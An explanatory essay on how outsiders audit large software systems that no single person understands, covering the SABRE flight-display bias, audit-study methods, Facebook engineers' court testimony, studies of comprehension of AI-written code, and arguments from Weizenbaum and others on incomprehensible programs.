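# Auditing large software systems from outside when no one person understands them

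## What an external audit is and what an auditor can see

An external audit of a software system is a systematic examination by people who neither built nor run it and who want to answer a stated question about how it behaves. The need for such audits was clear before the web existed, in the case of SABRE, the airline reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use a SABRE terminal to book seats on most airlines almost instantly, a task that had taken up to three hours by telephone and paper. SABRE listed other airlines' flights alongside American's because no airline flies everywhere, and agents would have had little use for a system that showed only one.

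American Airlines employees learned that travel agents tended to choose the first flight on the list, even when it was not the best one for the customer. The company then picked sorting criteria that favoured its own flights, a practice staff called "screen science", according to Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Before regulation, every airline-owned reservations system biased its display in favour of its owner, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997).

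In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a Seventh Circuit ruling on airline reservation systems, the judges explained one of the tricks with an invented example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's reservation system adds a 30-minute penalty to its competitor's flights before sorting, so it ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so a moderately alert agent is not fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few adjustments of this kind could push a more convenient flight onto a second screen that the agent might never call up. The judges thought this seemingly small advantage was worth millions of dollars to the systems' owners.

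Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight listed on SABRE was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. They complained to Congress. At its request, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, began investigating with the Justice Department in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and told Congress that the preferential display, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. Sandvig and colleagues use the name "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm if they couldn't bias it in their own favour.

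In July 1984 the Board issued its rule, which barred the systems from ranking flights by airline and required their operators to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight each one had. This requirement still appears in the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. In principle, then, anyone could write to American and find out how the list worked.

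The rules took effect in November 1984 but helped less than one might hope. Rival airlines soon alleged that screens were still biased, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some system owners had moved to criteria that looked neutral but favoured their own flights. Apollo, the system in which United had a large stake, gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the customer had requested. Anyone who asked for the criteria would have received a sensible-looking list, but this weighting favoured airlines that sent passengers through a hub to a connecting flight, as Apollo's main US owners did. It pushed down the single-plane flights of smaller airlines such as Alaska and Midwest Express.

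The US airlines later sold their stakes in the systems, and the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) set the ban on display bias to lapse that July. The current rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a flight search tool favour an airline if it discloses this at the top of the results. The rule doesn't require the tool's operator to hand over the criteria or to let outsiders scrape the site (collect its pages automatically with a program), so anyone who wants to know how the list works must again study the list itself.

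### What sets an external audit apart

Researchers define an algorithm audit differently. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021) defines it as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its inner workings and effects. That definition fits most of the published work but excludes audits done by reading the source code. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 published audits, counts any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. This includes studies that find no problem. One study in the review found that, contrary to a common suspicion, YouTube's comment moderation showed no political bias, and that extremism or falsehood explained the removals.

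"Systematic" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders found that if they attached their videos, with provocative thumbnails, as "responses" to popular clips about current affairs, YouTube would recommend them to people who had been watching the news. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a viewer who sees one such recommendation has learned very little, since it could have appeared for any number of reasons. It becomes a finding about YouTube only if it is part of a widespread pattern, which one person clicking around cannot establish.

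People outside the company conduct an external audit, unlike the company's own review. Internal reviewers may see everything and can act before a product ships, which outsiders can almost never do. But internal reviewers also answer to the company whose product they are judging. Bandy leaves internal auditing out of his review because it is part of development, while the audits he collects examine systems already in public use.

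Audits by a firm that the company pays are harder to classify. The firm is an outsider that neither built nor runs the system, so it meets the letter of the definition. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo such an audit every year. Unlike an academic or a journalist, however, the firm depends for its fee on the audited party (the company or public body that operates the system). This dependence affects how far the result can be trusted, but there is no general answer to how much it damages the findings.

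Financial auditing has a firm basis in law and an agreed standard to audit against, both of which software auditing mostly lacks. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) wrote that banking had statutory disclosure duties, stress tests and independent audits, but they expected no such tools for personalised digital media in the foreseeable future. The DSA has since changed that in Europe. Accountants can also compare a company's books with rules that the whole profession accepts. Sandvig and colleagues noted in 2014 that no such consensus existed for algorithms, so an auditor who finds that a search engine ranks its owner's services first must also argue that it shouldn't.

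Ordinary software testing uses the specification as its standard, so a tester checks whether the program does what its makers intended. Testing would not have caught screen science, because a display that put American's flights first was working as American had specified.

### The audit study

Auditing as a research method comes from the study of discrimination, not from accountancy. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed what social scientists now call the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. The researcher presents a landlord or an employer with applicants who match in every relevant respect except one, and compares how they fare.

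Sandvig and colleagues describe the version with job applications. The researcher writes two résumés with equal education and experience, puts the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other so that employers will read the applicants as white and African-American, and randomly decides which employer receives which. If the Emily résumés get clearly more replies across many employers, only the difference in names can systematically explain it. Social scientists call this a correspondence test because the first ones were sent by post. The alternative is to hire people, known as testers, to apply in person for a flat or a mortgage, for example. Testers can detect discrimination that happens face to face, but two people never differ in only one trait, and a tester who expects a cold reception may help cause it.

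Lawyers use audit studies as evidence in discrimination cases, so researchers tend to report simple percentages that a judge can follow.

Audit studies also raise ethical problems. They waste the time of everyone who answers a fake application, including honest people, and they work only if those people don't know about the study, so nobody gives consent. Researchers have accepted this because the evidence matters so much to society, but only within limits. In 2001 a professor at Columbia's business school sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to see how they handled customers. His dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

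The method changes when researchers audit platforms instead of landlords. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. A study of web search is almost bound to be a study of Google, which in 2014 had as much as 98 percent of the market in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that auditing a platform is more like investigative reporting or a prosecution than a survey. Landlords in the 1970s rarely had legal departments, but Sandvig and colleagues expected organised opposition from platform companies, especially the guilty ones.

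### Degrees of access

How much an auditor can establish depends a good deal on what the auditor can see. Many outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send the system inputs and look at the outputs, as any user can. Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of advertising on Google, one of those in Bandy's review, used this kind of access to analyse 2,184 searches for people's names. Ads suggesting an arrest tended to appear with names associated with Black people, while names associated with white people tended to bring up neutral ads or none. The searches revealed this pattern but not its cause. Bodo and colleagues, commenting on the same case, doubt that Google's developers intended it and think the software picked up its users' values, but nobody could confirm that from the ads alone.

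The next degree of access is partial data, where the company hands over some of its records and keeps the rest. Facebook, for instance, has compiled a dataset of all the web addresses that its users shared more than 100 times, for researchers to use. No outsider could gather that much by watching, but Facebook chose the threshold, and it excludes links that were shared only in a few small groups.

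An auditor with white-box access can inspect a system's source code, its settings or, if the system is a trained model, the model's internal values. In 2019, Matthews and colleagues used this kind of access to study forensic DNA software in New York City, tracing the effect of a supposedly minor change in the program's criteria for discarding data. After the change, the program more often excluded people whose DNA was in a sample and more often included people whose DNA was not. Someone who saw only the program's results would have had a hard time tracing those errors to a rule about discarding data. An auditor cannot always learn this much from code, because what a program does can depend heavily on the data it runs on.

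Auditors can learn the reason behind a choice from documents and staff, but not from outputs or code. Around 1991, American Airlines asked the Department of Transportation to make other reservation systems give less weight to elapsed time, the total length of a journey, when they ranked flights. The department noted that American's internal documents offered an explanation: ranking by elapsed time tended to push American's own flights down the list. An auditor could not have discovered this by searching for flights on a terminal. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, has the fullest access to documents and staff.

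A higher degree of access does not always include the lower ones. An auditor with the code may lack the data that the code runs on, and internal memos can describe a version of the system that no longer exists. In the SABRE affair, agents first learned that something was wrong from the system's outputs, the most limited form of access.

### Five designs for an audit

Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to carry the audit study over to internet platforms:

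1. In a code audit, researchers obtain the system's source code and study it.
2. In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what they do and see on the platform, or share records of it.
3. In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries and saves the results.
4. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, usually through false accounts (test accounts, in plainer language).
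5. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit people to use the platform on instruction and pass on what they see.

A sock puppet audit works like the housing study, but uses software instead of hired testers. A crowdsourced audit uses people again. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because using paid people is less likely to break American computer-misuse law than using a program.

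Seven years later, Bandy sorted 62 audits by method, using categories he credited to Sandvig and colleagues. Without saying so, he replaced their noninvasive user audit with the "carrier puppet", an impersonated user whose actions affect the live system and may carry over to real people. In Lambrecht and Tucker's 2019 study, for example, advertisements for careers in science and technology ran on real platforms and reached fewer women than men, although the targeting was neutral.

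| Method in Bandy's review | Studies |
|---|---|
| Direct scrape | 30 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 |
| Sock puppet | 12 |
| Code audit | 4 |
| Carrier puppet | 3 |

(The figures add up to 65 because three of the studies combined two methods.) Scraping was almost twice as common as the design that Sandvig and colleagues had favoured. Work in the missing category also continued. In one study, 183 users judged the accuracy of what advertising platforms and data brokers had recorded about them. Bandy files it under crowdsourcing, but it looks much more like asking users about their own experience than hiring them to test an algorithm. Researchers have since developed the idea further as data donation, in which users hand over their own records from a service.

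## How knowledge of a large system becomes divided among many people

In March 2022 Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, held a hearing to find out where Facebook kept its data about a few users who were suing it. The lawsuit concerned the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of people. Facebook had given Garrie a list of 55 internal systems that might contain the plaintiffs' data. He asked Eugene Zarashaw and Steven Elia, engineers who had each spent about a decade at the company, which of the 55 held the data that made up one user's profile. Zarashaw didn't believe "there's a single person that exists who could answer that question", according to the transcript attached to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022). Elia didn't recognise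 most of the names on the list and thought he had used about half a dozen of the systems.

The Intercept broke the story that September. Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data* reported that a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it "shouldn't be a surprise" if no single engineer could say where each piece of user information was.

Meta has a point. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, notes that one person has never needed to understand a whole system to develop software, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely. Many of Garrie's questions were also about advertising, which the two witnesses had little to do with. But Garrie had asked for less than the spokesperson implied. He wanted to know which systems held data about a user, not where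 every item was, and Zarashaw said that even identifying the systems would take "a significant team effort".

Elia told Garrie that each of the 55 systems had a team of engineers who knew it well, but warned that a team might not know all the ways other teams used its system. Someone who learned everything each team knew about its own system could therefore still miss many connections between systems. The 55 systems form 55 × 54 / 2 = 1,485 pairs, and in any pair one system might affect the other. Most pairs probably never interact, but somebody has to check to find out which ones do. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of systems. Doubling the number of systems to 110 would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, to 5,995.

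### Modules and the teams that build them

Engineers divide software into parts deliberately and for good reasons. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, made the classic argument for how to divide it, using a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line ("the red door" also becomes "red door the" and "door the red") and sorts the results alphabetically.

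The conventional design has one module for each step, and most of the modules work directly on the lines in the computer's memory. If a programmer changes how the memory holds the lines, every module has to change too. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines and answers requests from the others, such as one for the third character of the second word of line five. The other modules contain nothing about how it stores the lines, so the same change affects only one module. Parnas called this information hiding. A module's interface consists of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives.

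Parnas expected information hiding to help people understand software. Separate groups could write their modules with little need to talk, and a reader could study one module at a time. He judged that the conventional version of his example program would "only be comprehensible as a whole". But information hiding helps because people don't have to learn how other groups' modules work inside. That does little harm in a program like his example, which he estimated a good programmer could write in a week or two. In a system with hundreds of teams, it leaves most people knowing only their own module and the interfaces of a few others.

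According to Zarashaw, Facebook started with two or three general storage systems and added specialised ones when the general ones proved too slow or too expensive for particular products. One of these stores only photos and videos, which it handles far better than the general databases do. Zarashaw wasn't certain that it recorded which user a photo belonged to. To find one person's old photos, an engineer would have to get a list of photo identifiers from a different system and look up each one. The photo team could therefore know its own system perfectly and still be unable to say whose photos were in it.

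The teams that own a system can also lose track of what it is for. Elia said Facebook's teams were typically free to use any system that suited them, regardless of what its builders intended. There were often diagrams of how a system worked internally, but rarely of what data other teams sent through it. Zarashaw said, "Effectively the code is its own design document often," and added that this had terrified him when he joined.

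Parnas also observed that his two designs could produce identical running programs, since they differ in how people divide the work and not necessarily in what the computer does. Someone who sees only the running program therefore can't tell where one team's knowledge stops and another's begins.

A company's organisation chart may offer a better clue. In the 1968 article *How Do Committees Invent?*, the programmer Conway argued that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure, an idea now called "Conway's law". The reasoning is that two parts fit together only if their designers agree on how to connect them, and designers mostly reach such agreements with people they already talk to. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because Conway hadn't proved his thesis, and the law is still best treated as a rule of thumb.

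Facebook in 2022 looked much as Conway would have predicted. Elia recalled that over 500 teams had built thousands of APIs, the interfaces through which programs request or send data. Garrie asked where data from a company such as Netflix ended up. Zarashaw said that to answer with certainty, someone would have to find out which of these APIs Netflix used, then find the team behind each and ask it to trace everywhere the data went.

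### Knowledge that leaves with people

Even the team that built a module may stop understanding it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the proper aim of programming is for the programmers to build a theory, meaning their own understanding of how the program solves the problem at hand, and that the program's text is a by-product. On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. Naur wrote that a dead program can go on running and producing useful results, and that people notice it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

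At the hearing, Garrie recalled dead programs from his earlier work for banks. He said some of his clients had acquired other banks and taken over old systems that nobody knew the workings of. Moving the very wealthy customers off these systems would have cost too much, so the banks kept the systems running until the customers died. Zarashaw knew of nothing quite like this at Facebook, but his own answers showed that the knowledge of people who stay also goes out of date. He had last worked with the database for ads in 2015 or 2016, and with the code that Facebook gives to outside developers in about 2013 or 2014.

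A system's truck factor measures how much it depends on particular people. It is the number of team members who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) describes an automated way to estimate this number. The researchers applied their method to 133 systems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then surveyed the main contributors, whose answers supported the estimates. *Myth* (2024), a study of core developers who abandon projects, cites an earlier study of 20 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse), which found that they typically relied on only a few developers.

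*Myth* also summarises earlier research on how often these key people leave. Researchers developed a way to detect when a developer had abandoned a project, checked it with developers and applied it to 18 open-source projects. Every core developer took at least one break, and 45% stopped contributing for at least a year. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. Departures are therefore normal, but they needn't be fatal to a project. The full title of *Myth* calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. Naur's account is compatible with this, since a new team can rebuild a theory if it has the time, but an auditor who arrives before it has done so will have nobody to ask about the system.

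### Behaviour that changes without new code

Part of any large system's behaviour comes from outside the company. Most such systems contain libraries, ready-made code that other people wrote and maintain. The staff who use a library usually know little beyond its interface, and an update from its maintainers can change what the system does even if no employee has edited a line. A company's own code can also run in other companies' products. Facebook, for example, provides code that other companies build into their websites and apps, and what it receives from them depends partly on how they use that code. Zarashaw couldn't say, without checking, what Netflix sent to Facebook.

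Settings can change a system's behaviour too. Elia described a database at Facebook that recorded which outside apps had permission to use certain functions. Two apps could make the same request of the same code and get different results because of one entry in that database. Someone who had read all of the code but not the database could not predict this.

Live experiments multiply the versions of a product in use. A company often tests a change by giving it to a random share of its users and comparing them with the rest. If ten such experiments run independently, each with two versions, users can get any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The people running one experiment know their own two versions, but nobody designed most of the combinations, and an engineer who opens the product to see how it behaves sees only one combination.

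The hardest connections to spot involve learned components, which get their rules from training on data instead of from a programmer. Suppose a company has a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the items each user sees) and a separate model that picks advertisements. Neither sends requests to the other, so a diagram of interfaces would show no link between them. But the recommender influences what people click on, the company records the clicks, and the advertising model trains on that record. When the recommender's team changes its ranking, the advertising model may behave differently weeks later, and the advertising team will not find the reason in its own code.

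Even without this complication, shared data were hard to trace at Facebook. In an internal document quoted by Vice, a Facebook engineer compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. Engineers with permission could create new tables from old ones in Hive, an enormous data store, and Zarashaw said there was no way to list all the intermediate tables in which a given user appeared. He also didn't know how to find out which systems held the traits Facebook had inferred about people.

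### Code that AI wrote

Naur assumed that somebody had once understood the program. That may no longer be true when a developer describes a change in words and an AI system writes the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. This gap existed before AI, but AI can widen it very quickly.

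The best evidence on the speed comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues traditionally review before it goes into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the firm labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. AI may not account for all of the increase. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

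Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The drop in human review affected the firm's code in general, since a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes in the same month.

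Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so He and colleagues detected no sudden fall in quality. That is reassuring about obvious bugs, but the measure would miss many subtler defects. It also doesn't measure how well people understand the code. Review is one way a second person learns how a piece of code works, and roughly a third of changes at this firm now went through without a human reviewer.

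*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true, because the second covers only changes that somebody reviewed.

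Several researchers have directly tested whether developers understand such code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in both of the participant's solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

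| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. Some participants had barely looked at what the chatbot gave them. One said, "Tests pass, zap, done," and called it a problem for their future self. People using AI had also finished the programming about ten minutes sooner, which easily outweighs the extra half-minute they spent looking for errors. Each task involved writing a single function, so it is unclear whether the time saved would still outweigh the extra time spent finding errors in a large system.

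An AI agent that edits the code directly leaves the user less to do, and the loss of understanding seems to be greater. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

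Some studies have found little or no harm from AI assistance. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested programmers who were changing existing code. They scored 48% on comprehension with GitHub's AI assistant and 52% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oertel and colleagues say the study, with only 15 participants, could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI's help was no harder for other developers to build on. By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial in which professional engineers learned a new library, and those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

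These studies suggest that people lose understanding when they use AI, but that the loss is avoidable. In several of them, people who questioned or checked the AI's work understood more than those who accepted it, although careful people may just be more likely both to question or check the work and to understand it. The experiments with students and chatbots used models well behind the best of late 2026. Better models may write clearer code and explain it better, but they also give developers less reason to read the code.

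*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses interviews to describe teams that knowingly accepted working code before anyone could explain it. When a bug appeared, one developer said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it." The team then ran its tests to see whether the repair had worked. The software stays in use and, unlike Naur's dead programs, gets repaired, but no one on the team needs to hold its theory. The usual records may hide this, because a truck-factor estimate based on who submitted which code would credit the developer who typed the prompt.

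Fewer people may end up holding the knowledge that remains. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects after GitHub's AI assistant arrived. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own, as less experienced contributors produced more code that needed rework.

### What staff and documents can tell an auditor

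An auditor who interviews one team should expect a good account of that team's system and an incomplete account of whatever that system interacts with. Documents are also incomplete. A design diagram from Facebook might have shown Garrie how a database worked, but probably not whose data was in it. An AI-written component may have neither a knowledgeable author nor a design document. An auditor with a narrow question may not need to combine these partial accounts into a full understanding, even if someone could.

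Saying that nobody knows can also suit a company's interests. Facebook was resisting demands for data when its engineers testified, so it had good reason to stress how hard the search would be. In June 2022 the plaintiffs accused it of withholding at least 52 snapshots of their data from a tool it had never mentioned. Facebook replied that this data was largely a subset of what it had already handed over. Zarashaw's candour about the missing diagrams suggests that the engineers were sincere. Still, an engineer's not knowing whether a system holds certain data is no evidence that the data is absent.

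Zarashaw told Garrie that it was very difficult to start with a system and find everyone who used it. It was somewhat simpler, he said, to start with one specific use, find the engineers who had built it, and trace which systems it relied on. An auditor can do the same by picking one output, such as an advertisement that a particular person saw, and working backwards.

The plaintiffs had asked for the first five rows of all 11,051 Hive tables that Facebook had identified as possibly containing their data. In July 2022 Garrie, the court's expert, instead ordered each side to choose 250 tables for Facebook to search. Because the two sides didn't choose the tables at random, the search could show that Facebook held a certain kind of data, but it couldn't support an estimate of how much of it was in the other 10,551 tables.

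## Whether anyone can understand such a system in full

Facebook's engineers couldn't name every system that held one user's data, though Zarashaw thought that a team could work it out with enough effort. Whether anyone could go further and understand the whole of such a system depends on what "understand" means. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, gives a program small enough to show the possibilities. It finds the square root of a number X by starting with a guess, R = 1, and improving it:

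1. Divide X by R.
2. Replace R with the average of R and the result.
3. Subtract R² from X.
4. If the difference is more than 0.001 in either direction, go back to step 1. Otherwise, print the result and stop.

For X = 9, R goes from 1 to 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001, and the program stops. People who claim to understand this program could mean any of four things:

- They can predict its output for every possible input.
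- They can explain an output afterwards, for instance by listing the guesses that led to 3.0001.
- They can establish that one stated property always holds. For example, whenever the program stops, R² is within 0.001 of X. This follows from step 4 alone, however the program arrived at R.
- They belong to a team that jointly knows what no member knows. One colleague might know how the computer divides, and another might know the mathematics that shows why the guesses improve.

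Someone can have one of these abilities without the others, even with a program this short. Minsky points out that every line is clear, but it takes a mathematical analysis to show that the program will ever finish. For X = −4 it never finds an answer, because R² can't be negative, so the difference is always at least 4 in size. Somebody who had watched a thousand successful runs, and could explain each one, might still not know this. Knowing what the program is for doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. In the revised version of Minsky's essay, the last line prints the leftover difference instead of R, so for 9 the program would print about −0.0005 instead of about 3.

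### The case against full understanding

Minsky also described how programmers lose track of larger programs. One example was Warren Teitelman's program for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. At first, the program let the cannibals eat the missionaries. Teitelman then added an instruction that made the part of the program that measured progress reject the dangerous positions. Someone could add this instruction without knowing much about how that part worked. But another patch might keep that part from checking some of those positions, and then the cannibals would eat a missionary anyway. After enough partly understood patches, Minsky wrote, a programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected the problem to get worse once several programmers could patch the same program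 from different terminals. He was arguing that computers can do more than their programmers have precisely spelled out, so he didn't mean this as a complaint.

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, did mean it as a complaint. Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT, and he returned to the subject in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs" in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The 1972 version of his argument has four premises:

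1. Teams build the largest systems over many years, as patchworks of techniques strung together to make them work. His examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.
2. By the time such a system comes into use, most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work, so no single person or small team can understand its inner workings.
3. A patchwork has no theory behind it. Weizenbaum contrasted it with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab had a bug, a user who thought one of its results was wrong was disagreeing with a mathematical theory, and could go and check the theory. A patchwork's users have nothing comparable to check.
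4. Understanding takes time. Weizenbaum quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people might understand how a machine performed its task only long after it had finished.

Weizenbaum concluded that institutions were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly.

This is a strong case against predicting every output, but a weaker one against the other kinds of understanding. Wiener allowed that people may be able to comprehend any element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", so he worried that explanations would come too late to be useful. Weizenbaum ruled out understanding by one person or a small team, but a large team might still manage it together if enough of its members stayed. His premises also don't prevent anyone from establishing a single property of the system, although without a theory it is harder to say which properties it ought to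 have.

Explanations can also be too long to use. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's ideas, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a complete record of its search would explain the move in one sense but would be too long for anyone to read.

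Companies change very large systems all the time, even though nobody there understands the whole. Weizenbaum therefore went too far in expecting such systems to become immune to change. He thought any substantial modification would probably stop them working.

Weizenbaum didn't think people understood other things completely either. In a passage from his 1976 book that his granddaughter Natalie quotes on her blog, he wrote, "Understanding something always means understanding it at a certain level." An actuary uses mathematical tools without knowing their foundations, and shoppers count their change without knowing the axioms of arithmetic. If this is right, large systems are not unusual in being only partly understood, because the same is true of much else that people use and check successfully.

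His student Ronni Rosenberg argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Size alone doesn't make a system incomprehensible either. MACSYMA, a program for solving calculus problems, was enormous, but its users could understand it well enough, and spot its mistakes, because they knew calculus. Rosenberg admitted that knowing calculus would not tell anyone how to fix the code.

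People can also share a theory without sharing any code. Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others*, describes the method computers use to avoid congestion when they send each other data over the internet. The computers at both ends of a connection take part, but they often run programs written by different people, and two organisations may each keep their own program secret. Perhaps nobody has read both programs. Engineers can still reason about how the two will behave together, as long as both follow the same published method.

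Arbesman (2016), in *Tech’s Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an excerpt from his book *Overcomplicated*, extends the pessimistic argument to websites, stock exchanges, supply chains and many other systems. He argues that in many cases even the people who build and maintain these systems can't fully understand them, and that the forces behind this complexity will keep making systems incomprehensible whatever people do. Alexander (2016), in *The Rise of the Kluges*, a review of the book, explains that systems become this complex because engineers add new features to old ones, connect systems to other systems, and have to deal with more and more edge cases, which are rare situations that hardly affect overall performance but that the software must still handle.

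Arbesman's main example is 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. He suspects the cause was buggy software that no one fully understood. But the exchange traced its own failure to a mismatch in settings after a software update. Alexander also mentions a lawsuit in which outside experts examined Toyota's software after a number of fatal crashes. By his account, they blamed at least some of the deaths on an unpredictable interaction between different pieces of software. If so, outsiders were able to explain an interaction that nobody had predicted. Both cases are much better evidence for Arbesman's view that such failures are hard to predict than for his view that they are hard to explain.

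Arbesman recommends that people study technology the way biologists study nature, by observing and experimenting, without expecting to capture the whole in an elegant model. Much external auditing already works like this. Alexander largely agrees but doesn't want to give up on general theories. He points out that Newton worked out the mathematics of gravity while admitting that he didn't know its source. Newton's law still predicted the planets' motions precisely, and an auditor can likewise know one thing about a system precisely while knowing little about the rest.

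The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave another reason for pessimism in a 2016 article about machine learning. She distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies keep their systems secret, most people can't read code, and trained models work in ways that don't match human reasoning, on a scale that nobody can follow step by step. The first two aren't problems for a company's own engineers, but the third affects everyone. One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network doesn't divide the task into steps like these, so its internal numbers contain little that a reader would recognise as a reason.

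This makes it hard to explain why the network outputs a particular digit, but anyone with a copy of the network can predict the output by running it on the same image. A tester can also measure how often the network confuses a 5 with a 6. Researchers have since learned to interpret some, but not all, of what happens inside trained models.

### What arithmetic and logic rule out

Someone who tested a program on every possible combination of inputs could predict everything it does, but the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Suppose a program's output depends on 30 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the user is logged in. Testing all 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, would take about 12 days at 1,000 tests a second. With 60 such inputs, it would take about 36.5 million years. A million machines could reduce that to 36.5 years, but they would need about 39 billion years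 for 90 inputs.

A system that stores information from earlier requests needs even more test cases. If the response to a request with 30 binary inputs also depends on the previous request, the tester has to try every pair of requests, which makes 2⁶⁰ cases. A recommender system that takes hundreds of past clicks into account would need far more.

Someone can still establish a property of a program by reasoning about its code. For example, a program that reads 60 yes-or-no inputs and prints how many are "yes" can never print a number above 60, because the count starts at zero and rises by at most one for each input. This argument takes a few seconds to read and covers every case that the tester would have needed 36.5 million years to try.

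No general recipe can find such arguments for every program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

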